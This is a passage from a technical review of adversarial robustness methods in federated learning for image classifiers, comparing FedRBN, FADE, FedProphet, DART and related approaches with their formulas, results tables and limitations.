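| Hong and colleagues | DomainNet | 20% | 62.5% / 28.1% | 61.6% / 35.7% |
| FADE | Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 90.35% / 62.14% | 89.85% / 82.92% |
| FADE | CIFAR-10 | 20% | 86.80% / 53.08% | 81.71% / 57.28% |
| FedProphet | CIFAR-10 | about a third | 84.81% / 42.88% | 79.74% / 56.76% |
| FedProphet | Caltech-256 | about a third | 78.38% / 3.14% | 46.56% / 19.76% |

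On CIFAR-10, FedRBN is 4 points less robust than full adversarial training in the FADE test and 14 points less robust in the FedProphet test. Two conditions in the FADE test favored FedRBN. Each client was tested on the same mix of classes it was trained on, so two classes made up 80% of its test images. Tang and colleagues also assumed an ideal detector that always identified adversarial images correctly and chose the matching statistics. They acknowledge that this makes FedRBN look more robust than it would with a real detector. They also used a different formula for the missing statistics, which starts from a strong client's adversarial mean and shifts it by a tenth of the difference between the two clients' clean means.

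Tang and colleagues mention neither of these allowances for the FedProphet test. They attribute FedRBN's poor result to most clients being unable to run adversarial training, which can't be the whole explanation. The "about a third" in the table is an estimate from their list of devices, assuming that each type is equally likely and has between 0 and 20% of its memory free. By that estimate, the FedProphet test had more strong clients than the FADE test. However, free memory in the FedProphet test changed from round to round, so a client could train adversarially in one round and cleanly in the next, whereas the FADE test kept the same strong clients throughout.

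Hong and colleagues designed FedRBN for clients whose images differ in style, but both later tests used label skew, where clients have different mixes of classes. On Caltech-256, FedRBN has almost no robustness, and none under AutoAttack. Anyone considering the method should first test it on their own kind of data, using one set of statistics for all inputs unless they have a real detector.

### FADE: training one module at a time

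FedRBN reduces computation but doesn't help a client that can't fit the network in memory. FADE addresses both computation and memory limits by splitting the network into modules, which are blocks of consecutive layers. A weak client trains one module at a time, while a strong client can train the whole network as a single module.

Normally a layer can't be trained alone, because its gradient comes from the loss at the end of the network. FADE gives each module its own loss by attaching an auxiliary output layer, a small linear classifier that predicts the class directly from the module's output. The client discards these classifiers after training. A round has four steps:

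1. Each selected client picks one of its modules at random.
2. The client runs its images through the earlier layers to get the module's inputs, called features.
3. It attacks those features with PGD-10, or the images themselves if it has the first module, and trains the module and its auxiliary layer on the result.
4. It uploads the module. The server averages each layer over the clients that trained it in that round.

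The second step needs the current weights of all the earlier layers. The published algorithm lists only the download of the chosen module, so real downloads would be larger than listed. Peak memory need not rise much, since the client can run the earlier layers forward one at a time.

#### When robust modules make a robust network

A module can be robust by its own loss and still pass on a feature change that causes errors in the next module, because its auxiliary classifier might be insensitive to that change. FADE therefore needs a condition that links the modules.

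Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the attacker's limit on the image and $\varepsilon_m$ the limit used to attack the output of module $m$ when training the next one. The whole network is robust if each $\varepsilon_m$ is at least as large as the biggest change that module $m$ can pass on. To bound that change, FADE assumes that the auxiliary loss is $\mu_m$-strongly convex in the module's output, which means that it curves upward by at least $\mu_m$ in every direction. If an attack changes the output by $r$ and raises the loss by at most $c_m$, then

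$$g^{\top}r+\frac{\mu_m}{2}\|r\|^2\le c_m$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the auxiliary loss at the clean output. Completing the square, with $g_m=\|g\|$, gives

$$\|r\|\le\frac{1}{\mu_m}\Big(g_m+\sqrt{g_m^2+2\mu_m c_m}\Big)$$

Setting $\varepsilon_m$ to at least the right-hand side prepares the next module for any change it might receive. Repeating the argument from the first module to the last covers the whole network. For example, with $g_m=0.1$, $c_m=0.05$ and $\mu_m=1$, the next module must resist changes of length up to 0.43. If the curvature $\mu_m$ is only 0.1, this length rises to 2.4.

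A linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss does not meet the assumption. With ten classes, it has ten outputs but may have thousands of input features, so many changes to the features leave all ten outputs the same. The loss is flat in those directions, so $\mu_m$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Tang and colleagues point out this weakness in their later FedProphet paper.

FADE's experiments did not use the bound to set the perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10, the limit for the images was 8/255, and a search over smaller fractions of it gave 3/255 or 4/255 for the later modules. The evidence that FADE works is therefore its measured accuracy rather than the theorem.

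#### Weight decay on the auxiliary layer

Training a module on its own loss can move its weights in a different direction from training the whole network. *FADE* calls this mismatch objective inconsistency, and reduces it by adding a penalty on the auxiliary layer's weights $\theta_m$:

$$\lambda_m\|\theta_m\|^2$$

Smaller weights make the auxiliary loss less sensitive to changes in the features. If the rest of the network is also robust, this brings the auxiliary loss's gradient closer to that of the whole network's loss, because both gradients are small. The penalty tightens the robustness bound by reducing $g_m$ but loosens it by reducing $\mu_m$.

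Tang and colleagues varied $\lambda_m$ from 0.0001 to 0.1. As it increased, clean accuracy rose and then dropped quickly, and robust accuracy followed the same pattern in most cases. The best value depended on the setup. With one shared CIFAR-10 model, it was 0.1 for two modules, 0.003 for three and 0.03 for four. Each new value of $\lambda_m$ or perturbation limit requires another adversarial training run, so this tuning belongs on a server with simulated clients.

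#### Accuracy and savings

In the CIFAR-10 results below, 20% of the clients trained the whole network adversarially. The others trained as shown, except in the first row, where every client trained the whole network. The pass counts are averages over a weak client's modules and exclude the single forward run that produces the features.

| Training on the weak clients | Passes per batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
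|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, adversarial | 11 | 64.73% | 33.27% |
| Whole network, clean | 1 | 74.77% | 19.22% |
| FADE, 2 modules | 5.5 | 65.42% | 32.22% |
| FADE, 3 modules | 3.7 | 64.72% | 31.81% |
| FADE, 4 modules | 2.75 | 63.19% | 29.33% |
| FADE, mixture of 2, 3 and 4 modules | 2.75 to 5.5 | 65.53% | 32.03% |

With two or three modules, FADE is within 1.5 points of full adversarial training on both measures. Using four modules lowers robust accuracy by another 2.5 points, but it remains 10 points higher than when the weak clients train only on clean examples. All methods ran for at most 2,000 rounds. Even with no strong clients, FADE's robust accuracy was comparable to that of full adversarial training, and with 40% strong clients it was almost the same in most experiments.

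*FADE* reports that computation falls by 50% with two modules and 75% with four, as expected from training half or a quarter of the network at a time. With four modules, a weak client still does nearly three times as much computation as it would in clean training of the whole network.

The reported memory savings are more than 40% with two modules and more than 70% with four. For the smaller Fashion-MNIST network, the paper's parameter counts give 39%. But these figures cover only the weights a client loads, not its activations. When VGG-11 is split into four, the first module has 22% of the weights but produces 92% of the convolutional layers' output values. With batches of 50 and momentum, the earlier memory formula gives about 147 MB for the whole network and 54 MB for that module, a saving of 63%. The saving is smaller if the software also stores the outputs of the normalisation layers.

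### FedProphet: training the modules in order

FedProphet (2025), a later system by much of the same group, starts all clients on the first module. They train it for up to 500 rounds, stopping early if accuracy has not improved for 50. The server then freezes that module and moves all clients on to the next. This gives each module stable inputs, whereas in FADE the inputs keep changing as other clients retrain the earlier layers.

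The server builds each module by adding layers one at a time until the next layer would exceed the memory that the weakest clients can reserve. This splits VGG16 and ResNet34 into seven modules each and reduces the memory needed by about 80% compared with training the whole network. Unlike FADE's figures, this estimate includes activations, gradients and momentum.

#### The strong-convexity term

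FedProphet fixes the gap in FADE's theorem by adding a term to each module's loss:

$$\ell_m=\ell_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\frac{\mu}{2}\|z_m\|_2^2$$

where $z_m$ is the module's output. The extra term curves upward by $\mu$ in every direction, including those that the auxiliary classifier ignores. Penalising the change in $z_m$ directly would be more obvious, but a client would then have to hold the activations of both the clean and the attacked batch in memory.

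The term seems to matter more for the proof than for the results. Raising $\mu$ from 0 to $10^{-5}$, the value in the main experiments, improved robust accuracy only slightly, and values of $10^{-4}$ or more could make training diverge. The guarantee at $10^{-5}$ is also very loose. If an attack can raise the loss by 0.1, the upper bound on the length of the change in the module's output is at least $\sqrt{0.2/10^{-5}}\approx 141$, while the change to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of at most 1.7.

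#### Adjusting the size of the perturbation

Training every module against the worst change it might receive would lower clean accuracy too much, so FedProphet uses a fraction of the measured change. When a module is finished, the clients attack its inputs and report how far its output moves. FedProphet averages these distances and multiplies the result by a factor $\alpha$ to set the limit on the change used to train the next module. Starting with a small $\alpha$, such as 0.3, makes training more stable.

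The server then adjusts $\alpha$ by comparing the ratio of clean to robust accuracy with the ratio at the end of the previous module. It raises $\alpha$ by 0.1 if the ratio has risen by more than 5%, because the model has become too weak against attacks, and lowers $\alpha$ by 0.1 if the ratio has fallen by more than 5%. Suppose the previous module ended with 75% clean and 50% robust accuracy, a ratio of 1.5. If the model now has 78% clean and 48% robust accuracy, the ratio is 1.63, which is above the threshold of 1.575, so the server raises $\alpha$.

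To report robust accuracy, the clients have to attack validation images through all the modules trained so far. A PGD attack needs gradients through all of those modules, so it takes more memory than training one module, unless the client uses smaller batches for validation.

#### Extra modules for strong clients

A strong client can train the current module together with some of the later ones. Its loss then comes from the auxiliary layer of the last module it trains, which is closer to the loss of the whole network. Tang and colleagues call these clients "prophets", because they train ahead of the others. The server assigns as many modules as meet two conditions:

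- They must fit in the client's free memory.
- The client must be able to train them in no more time than the slowest client needs for the current module.

Strong clients can do more work without making anyone wait longer. In VGG16, a forward run through the first three modules takes 2.6, 4.9 and 6.0 billion operations respectively. In the time the slowest client takes to run the first module, a client five times as fast can do up to $5\times 2.6=13$ billion. It therefore trains the first two modules, which take 7.5 billion, but not the third, which would bring the total to 13.5 billion.

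#### Main results

Tang and colleagues compared FedProphet with joint training, in which every client trains the whole network with PGD-10 and swaps memory when necessary. Each type of device was equally likely in the balanced setting, while slow devices with little memory were more common in the unbalanced one. They measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Dataset and devices | Joint training: clean / robust | FedProphet: clean / robust | Speedup |
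|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 79.74% / 56.76% | 77.79% / 59.22% | 2.4× |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 79.74% / 56.76% | 76.47% / 59.51% | 1.9× |
| Caltech-256, balanced | 46.56% / 19.76% | 45.04% / 19.74% | 10.8× |
| Caltech-256, unbalanced | 46.56% / 19.76% | 43.39% / 14.93% | 7.7× |

In three of the four settings, FedProphet is about as robust as joint training or more so, and loses between 1.5 and 3.3 points of clean accuracy. In the unbalanced Caltech-256 setting, it loses nearly 5 points of robust accuracy, a quarter of what joint training achieves, so the paper's claim of comparable or better accuracy and robustness in every setting is too strong.

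Removing parts of the system helps explain the weaker result. These figures are for balanced devices.

| Version | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | Caltech-256: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Full FedProphet | 77.79% / 59.22% | 45.04% / 19.74% |
| No adjustment of perturbation size | 79.04% / 56.98% | 59.99% / 10.80% |
| No extra modules for strong clients | 71.66% / 57.18% | 14.67% / 7.93% |

On Caltech-256, FedProphet depends heavily on its strong clients. Without their extra modules, it does worse than the small network that fits on every device. It will probably also do somewhat worse in the unbalanced setting, which has fewer strong devices. If nearly all devices are weak and the task is hard, the small network may be the better choice.

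The speedups were measured on emulated devices and include computation and memory swapping, but not communication. Most of the gain comes from avoiding swapping, so a device with enough memory for the whole network would gain much less. Training seven modules for up to 500 rounds each can take 3,500 rounds, compared with 500 for joint training. The total upload need not grow, since a weak client sends only one module per round, but clients must be available for many more rounds. A client that joins late must also download the frozen modules before it can compute its features.

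### Why narrower copies of the network do worse

A weak client can train a narrower copy of the network, with fewer filters in every layer, instead of a block of consecutive layers. The server averages each weight over the clients that trained it. HeteroFL always gives clients of the same size the same filters, FedDrop picks them at random, and FedRolex shifts the selection from round to round so that all filters get trained. Tang and colleagues added PGD-10 to all three. The small network in the first row needs about as little memory as the narrow copies, and every client trains all of it.

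| Method | CIFAR-10, balanced | CIFAR-10, unbalanced | Caltech-256, balanced | Caltech-256, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 66.57% / 54.33% | same | 25.64% / 13.49% | same |
| HeteroFL | 51.63% / 39.36% | 55.25% / 43.05% | 27.80% / 8.70% | 9.43% / 3.04% |
| FedDrop | 65.92% / 54.21% | 63.26% / 53.21% | 27.10% / 11.87% | 11.68% / 6.54% |
| FedRolex | 67.14% / 54.13% | 66.44% / 53.25% | 30.18% / 11.78% | 12.51% / 5.80% |

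None of the three methods is more robust than the small network in any setting. FedRolex comes close on CIFAR-10, but there the large shared network gives almost no benefit over the small one. On Caltech-256 with unbalanced devices, all three have less than half the small network's robust accuracy.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch like the one that affects separately trained modules. Each client attacks its own narrow copy and trains it to resist. The full network contains combinations of filters that no weak client has trained together, so an attacker can look for a change to the input that fools the full network even though the narrow copies resist it. Clients with different copies also send back more varied updates, which makes adversarial training less stable. HeteroFL has the further problem that only strong clients train some of the filters, which may explain why it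 does so much worse than the other two on CIFAR-10.

Dividing the network into modules has an advantage here because each client trains its layers at full width. FedProphet also keeps the frozen earlier modules unchanged in the finished network.

### The attack still runs inside each module

Splitting the network makes each pass shorter but does not reduce the number of passes. With PGD-10, a client still runs its module forward and backward eleven times for every weight update. If each of FedProphet's seven modules trained for the full 500 rounds, a weak client selected in every round would do about as much adversarial computation in total as in 500 rounds of joint training.

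Combining training in modules with an attack that needs less computation is an obvious next step, which *FADE* leaves to future work. With FGSM, a client that trains a quarter of the network at a time would need about half a pass per batch, plus the forward pass to compute its features. That is less computation than clean training of the whole network. The risk is catastrophic overfitting inside a module, where the attack acts on features and the limit on the perturbation may change during training. A PGD-10 check on the module alone could miss a weakness that appears only when the modules work together, so the server would also need to attack the assembled network, using images it is allowed to hold.

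## Robust training on the server with public data

All the methods so far require at least some clients to run the attack. The server can run it instead if it has suitable images. It can't use the clients' private images, so it uses proxy data, which are real public images that stand in for them. The clients train on clean data, and the server averages their weights as usual. In some rounds, the server then trains the averaged model for robustness on the proxy data and sends out the result in place of the plain average.

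If adversarial training uses PGD-7, moving it to the server cuts a client's work from 8 passes per batch to 1. The client's peak memory does not fall, so a network that is too large for the device still needs memory swapping, but only for that one pass. The server needs only the average of the clients' weights, so the procedure works with secure aggregation, unlike FedRBN, which matches individual clients.

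Keeping a dataset on the server is not unusual in federated learning. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* lists regularisation, distillation and detecting malicious clients among the uses of such a dataset.

The server can do the robust training before the first round, every few rounds, or after the last round. The timing matters because clean training includes no adversarial examples, so each later round of it can undo some of the robustness.

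### DART: the losses and the schedule

Bekdache and Shanbhag's DART (2025) is the most fully developed system of this kind. It trains for corruption robustness, and they did not test it against FGSM, PGD or any other attack.

A DART session starts with two copies of the averaged model. One is the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, and the other is the student, which the server trains. For each proxy image, the server makes two altered versions with AugMix, a procedure that blends the image with randomly rotated, sheared, shifted or recoloured copies of itself. The student minimises

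$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_s)}_{\text{distillation}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathrm{JS}(p_s,\,p_{s,1},\,p_{s,2})}_{\text{consistency}}$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_s$ are the class probabilities that the teacher and student assign to the original image, and $p_{s,1}$ and $p_{s,2}$ are the student's probabilities for the altered versions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as the difference between them increases. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far several sets of probabilities are from their average. The main experiments use $\alpha=10$.

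The distillation loss preserves what the model learned from the clients, and the consistency loss trains the student to produce similar outputs when an image changes in ways that don't affect its content. Neither loss needs labels, so the proxy images don't have to belong to the clients' classes. For example, CIFAR-10 has no correct label for a photograph of a wolf, but if the teacher gives it a 70% probability of being a dog, the student can still be trained to match that prediction.

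In one test with ResNet-18, both losses turned out to be necessary:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training only | 93.58% | 75.09% |
| Distillation loss only | 93.46% | 75.36% |
| Consistency loss only | 19.24% | 17.53% |
| Both | 92.08% | 80.79% |

The collapse without distillation makes sense, since a model can be perfectly consistent by giving every image the same answer.

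In the main experiments, training lasts 1,000 rounds and the server runs a session every 200 rounds. A session lasts at most 200 epochs and ends early if the loss on held-out proxy images stops improving. The student's learning rate is 0.001, a hundredth of the clients' rate, which helps the student stay close to the teacher.

### The bound on clean error

Training on images from a different source could damage accuracy on the clients' own images. Bekdache and Shanbhag prove a limit on this damage. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

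$$R_{\text{student}}\le R_{\text{teacher}}+\theta(\gamma)+\frac{2}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}+\frac12\,d$$

where $R$ is the error rate on clean client images. The proof starts from the fact that the student can be wrong where the teacher is right only if they disagree. The last three terms limit how often that happens:

- $\theta(\gamma)$ is the share of proxy images on which the teacher is unsure, meaning that its two highest class probabilities differ by at most $\gamma$. A small change in the student's outputs can change the answer on these images.
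- $\delta$ is the average KL divergence between teacher and student on the proxy images, which is what the distillation loss reduces. If it is small, the student rarely overturns a confident answer.
- $d$ measures the mismatch between the proxy and client images. It is large if two models could agree on nearly all the proxy images and still disagree on many client images.

Increasing $\gamma$ reduces the third term but counts more images as unsure. If $\gamma=0.5$, the teacher is unsure about 10% of the proxy images, and $\delta=0.005$, the bound allows the error to rise by $0.1+0.2=0.3$, or 30 percentage points, even when the proxy and client images match perfectly. Measured clean accuracy usually fell by between 1 and 2 points, so the bound is too loose to predict the actual loss.

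The bound is more useful as a guide to choosing proxy data. The images should resemble the clients', and the server can discard any the teacher classifies with low confidence. The server can measure $\theta$ and $\delta$, but not $d$, because that would require client images. The bound also covers only clean error, so it does not guarantee robustness.

### What DART gains and loses

Bekdache and Shanbhag divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round, and gave the server CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 other classes. They tested four ways of training and combining the clients' models, each with and without DART. They set the label skew with a single parameter, where 100 gives each client a nearly even mix of classes and 0.1 gives a very uneven one.

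Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 19 kinds of corruption. FedProx is federated averaging with a penalty when a client's model moves far from the shared model. FedAugMix runs robust training on the clients.

| Skew parameter | FedAvg | FedAvg + DART | FedProx | FedProx + DART | FedAugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.3 / 70.5% | 89.2 / 77.4% | 91.4 / 72.7% | 90.2 / 79.0% | 89.3 / 82.5% |
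| 10 | 89.5 / 69.6% | 88.3 / 75.8% | 90.6 / 71.9% | 88.7 / 77.2% | 89.1 / 82.5% |
| 1 | 87.8 / 65.6% | 83.2 / 68.4% | 88.9 / 70.2% | 87.1 / 73.9% | 84.6 / 76.6% |
| 0.1 | 49.0 / 37.1% | 43.0 / 32.9% | 68.0 / 56.7% | 66.9 / 58.7% | 44.2 / 37.5% |

Averaged over the three milder levels of skew and all four methods, DART raises accuracy on corrupted images by 4.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Most of the gain comes from noise and blur. With FedAvg and nearly even data, accuracy under Gaussian noise rises from 47.8% to 64.0%, while accuracy on brightened images falls slightly.

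Those averages leave out the most extreme skew, where three of the four methods do worse with DART on both measures. Including it halves the average gain to 2.1 points and raises the loss of clean accuracy to 2.8 points. Results at this level of skew vary a lot between runs, so the individual drops are uncertain. But a poor result would not be surprising, because an averaged model with 49% accuracy is a bad teacher and distillation preserves its mistakes.

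Robust training on the clients gives better results than robust training on the server when the data are spread fairly evenly across clients. FedAugMix beats DART with FedProx on corrupted images by 3.5 points at a skew parameter of 100 and by 5.3 at 10, though it takes about 2.6 times as long on the client. At 0.1, where the data are much more skewed, DART with FedProx scores far higher than all the client-side methods tested. Nearly all of that lead comes from FedProx, which scores 56.7% without DART, compared with 41.5% for the best client-side method.

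FedAvg with DART did better than FedAugMix when clients had little time to train. In a test with ten clients and about 1,000 seconds of training per client, FedAvg with DART completed 83 rounds and reached 75.9% accuracy on corrupted images, while FedAugMix completed only 27 rounds and reached 66.0%. When DART ran after every round, FedAugMix overtook FedAvg with DART only after each client had trained for about 2,200 seconds.

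The choice between two public datasets made little difference. With 50,000 public images on the server, FedAvg with DART scored 80.7% on corrupted images using CIFAR-100 and 80.9% using Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Doubling the Tiny ImageNet images to 100,000 added 0.7 points. But both datasets contain everyday objects much like those in CIFAR-10, so these results are weak evidence about medical scans or factory images, where a close public match may be harder to find. DART can also use generated images.

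### From corruptions to attacks

To train for adversarial robustness, the server could replace DART's random alterations with PGD examples. It needs no labels for this either, because it can attack the agreement between teacher and student. For a proxy image $x$, the attack looks for the permitted change that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's clean output:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(x)\,\|\,p_s(x+\delta)\big)$$

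The student then learns to match the teacher's clean output on both versions of the image.

```
SERVER SESSION (x is a batch of proxy images)
  teacher = averaged model, frozen
  student = copy of averaged model
  for each batch x:
    q = teacher(x)
    z = clip(x + random(-eps, eps), 0, 1)
    repeat s times:
      g = gradient in z of KL(q, student(z))
      z = clip(z + alpha * sign(g), x - eps, x + eps)
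      z = clip(z, 0, 1)
    loss = KL(q, student(x)) + beta * KL(q, student(z))
    update student
```

The attack needs a random start because the student and teacher are identical at the beginning of a session. The divergence and its gradient are therefore both zero at the clean image, and an attack starting there would have no direction to move in. The factor $\beta$ sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy.

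This procedure is derived from DART, and no federated study appears to have tested it. There are two reasons to expect smaller gains than the corruption results suggest. The teacher is not robust, so some of its answers may depend on details that an attacker can easily change, and no student could keep giving those answers under attack. The student also learns to resist attacks on proxy images, and this resistance may not carry over to the clients' images.

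A result outside federated learning supports the second concern. DeACL takes a network pretrained without labels and trains a copy to keep the original's outputs under attack. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) found that DeACL barely improved robustness to PGD-based attacks on most tasks. The exception was image classification on STL-10, a dataset drawn from ImageNet. A close match between the proxy data and the clients' data may therefore matter more for adversarial robustness than it did for DART.

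#### Robust distillation needs a robust teacher

Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) and Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD) also train a student on adversarial examples to match a teacher. As Bekdache and Shanbhag explain, however, both start with an adversarially trained teacher and are mainly meant to compress a large robust network into a small one. RSLAD also uses the teacher's class probabilities as the student's targets.

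In the server procedure above, the teacher is the average of cleanly trained models, so it has no robustness to pass on. It supplies only predictions on clean inputs, and the student must become robust by training on adversarial examples generated against it during the session.

A server could use ARD or RSLAD if it first trained a large robust teacher on labelled public data with the same classes as the clients' task. Adversarially training the teacher would add to the server's computation. The teacher would not have been trained on the clients' data, so the system would need another way to keep what the client models had learned from it.

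### Starting from a robust model

The server can also do the adversarial training on labelled public data before the first round, and send the clients a model that is already robust. This takes one training run, or none if a suitable robust model is available to download. The difficulty is keeping the model robust through hundreds of rounds of clean training.

No federated study of this arrangement appears to be available either, but research on transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, comes close. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-100 and then trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images. In some runs they froze every layer except the last. In others they trained the whole network with a penalty for moving its features, the inputs to the last layer, away from those of the robust model:

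$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,\|z(x)-z_0(x)\|_2$$

where $z$ gives the features of the model in training and $z_0$ those of the original robust model.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, all layers, $\lambda=10^{-7}$ | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| Clean, all layers, $\lambda=0.001$ | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Clean, all layers, $\lambda=0.005$ | 79.35% | 17.61% |
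| Clean, last layer only | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.25% | 45.84% |

When the penalty was close to zero, clean training destroyed the robustness. The first 10,000 updates changed only the last layer, so the robustness was lost during the next 10,000. A penalty of 0.005 kept as much robustness as freezing the features did, and clean accuracy was 7 points higher. The resulting model was still less than half as robust as one adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

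The penalty would add little work for a client, which can run its images through the original robust model once and store the features instead of rerunning that model every epoch. Shafahi and colleagues did this, but they had to give up random image alterations such as cropping, which would have changed the features.

A close match between the public and private data helps a great deal. When the same group moved a robust CIFAR-10 model to clean training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 45.84% to 45.31% with a penalty of just 0.00001. A federated server would seldom have such closely matched data, because it would then have little need for the clients' data.

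#### Why clean training erodes robustness

Clean training pushes a model to use any feature that helps predict the label, including faint patterns that an attacker can change within the perturbation limit. Adversarial training makes the model rely less on these patterns, but later clean training pushes it back toward them. Averaging the clients' models probably doesn't prevent this, because clean training pushes them all in the same direction.

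*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) reports the clean and robust accuracy of a vision transformer during fine-tuning on Caltech-256. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates, while robust accuracy rose to about 25% at update 400 and then fell to about 10%. Clean accuracy can therefore stay high while robust accuracy falls. These results do not show how fast a robust model would lose its robustness, because the transformer had no adversarial training before fine-tuning and the attack limit was only 1/255.

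In the same study, accuracy on images in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches instead of photographs, rose and fell with clean accuracy. DART's schedule is therefore a poor guide for adversarial training, because 200 clean rounds between sessions may be acceptable for corruption robustness but far too many for adversarial robustness. With 500 images per client and batches of 64, those 200 rounds amount to 1,600 sequential updates, at a learning rate 100 times the one Shafahi and colleagues used in their main experiments.

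Lowering the clients' learning rate may not be enough to preserve robustness. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) studied robustness to shifted images, not attacks. In its main ablation, smaller learning rates reduced the loss of robustness but did not prevent it. In another test, a very low rate with a different optimiser, AdamW, preserved robustness, so the optimiser matters too.

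#### Freezing the features

The safest way to preserve the robustness gained on the server is to have clients train only the last layer. This also uses fewer client resources than ordinary clean training. The client mostly runs forward passes, which take about a third of the computation of a combined forward and backward pass. It doesn't have to store activations for the frozen layers, and it uploads only the last layer.

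Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out when such a classifier resists attack. Let $g(x)$ be the frozen features, $f_j(x)$ the score for class $j$ and $W_j$ that class's weights in the last layer. If the model predicts class $y$, no permitted change $\delta$ can alter the prediction as long as

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

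for every such $\delta$. For example, if the predicted class leads by 3 and the weights differ by 1.5, the attack has to move the features by more than 2. Training the last layer can change the right-hand side, but the left-hand side depends entirely on the model that the server supplied. A server can estimate how far an attack moves the features from unlabelled images, so it can compare several candidate models before choosing one.

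The pretraining data also affect how well robustness transfers. An attack raised the loss on CIFAR-10 by 0.74 with features from a robust CIFAR-100 model, and by 4.14 with features from a robust ImageNet model. Nern and colleagues suggest that the cause is the gap between ImageNet and the low-resolution CIFAR images, though the two models may differ in other ways.

Freezing the pretrained features does not always give a good model. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared clean and adversarial fine-tuning from the same robust ImageNet models. On Caltech-256, training only the last layer on clean images kept at least 20 points more robust accuracy than the other clean fine-tuning methods, with similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was not clearly more robust than those methods and had lower clean accuracy, probably because the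 frozen features suited those images less well.

Clients that have the compute for some adversarial training get more from a robust start. Hua and colleagues attributed 99% of one transformer's final robustness on Caltech-256 to adversarial training during fine-tuning when they fine-tuned the whole network. When they trained only the last layer, the share was 13%, and the rest came from pretraining. A robust start still matters for methods that train few weights. None of the methods that trained only part of the network reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from an ordinary pretrained model, even with PGD-7.

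Clients might not need PGD for adversarial training. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM and PGD for fine-tuning a whole transformer on Caltech-256. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the best robust accuracy with FGSM was only 0.3 points lower than with PGD. At 12/255, the gap was 3.2 points, and catastrophic overfitting could still occur. If the server supplied a robust model and the clients fine-tuned it with FGSM, they would need 2 passes per batch. This seems a more promising use of pretraining than having the clients train every layer on clean data.

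### Choosing when to train

| Timing | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | One training run, or a downloaded model | All later clean training can erode it |
| Every few rounds | Restores robustness repeatedly | The server repeats the work |
| After the last round | No clean training follows | One session has to do everything |

DART is the only paper that directly compares the last two, and it does so only for corruption robustness. Bekdache and Shanbhag trained four clients for 200 rounds, with either one server training session at the end or one every 25 rounds. For ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images was 81.98% with one session and 83.39% with eight. Two other networks gained about 1 point or less from the extra sessions. Clean accuracy barely changed. A server with limited capacity could therefore reasonably start by testing a single final session.

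Both schedules end with a session, as do DART's main experiments, where the fifth session follows round 1,000. The published accuracies were therefore measured right after robust training, not after the 200 clean rounds between sessions. A system that trains continuously should release the model produced by a session, not simply the newest averaged model. Clients that later personalise the released model with clean training may erode its robustness.

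Starting from a robust model, running frequent robust training sessions on the server and ending with a final session could work together to improve adversarial robustness. With a robust starting model, the first session would not have to build all the robustness, and the final session would restore some of what clean training had removed. Nobody seems to have measured this combination under PGD or AutoAttack.

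### The closest federated test under attack

In federated learning research, the clients usually do the adversarial training. A 2024 survey, *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, classes it as a client-side defence but notes that lightweight devices lack the resources for it.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness through Bias Variance Decomposition*, moved part of the job. In their system, Fed_BVA, the server holds a few labelled images and makes adversarial versions of them. The clients add these to their own clean data and train on both. The attack maximises

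$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(w_k;x,y)+\lambda H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)$$

where $w_k$ and $p_k$ are the weights and class probabilities of client $k$'s model. The first term is the clients' average loss. The entropy $H$ is high when their average prediction is spread over many classes, as it is when the clients disagree. The attack therefore looks for images that the clients get wrong or disagree about. The clients supply the gradients for the shared images, a small job because there are so few of them.

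The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-20. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for the digits, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 16/255 for CIFAR-10. Each client had at most two classes of digits.

| Training | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 98.0 / 15.8% | 89.0 / 6.2% |
| Fed_BVA | 96.9 / 46.9% | 88.9 / 10.4% |
| Adversarial training on clients | 97.2 / 41.5% | 83.3 / 56.1% |
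| Both | 96.5 / 67.0% | 83.3 / 56.4% |

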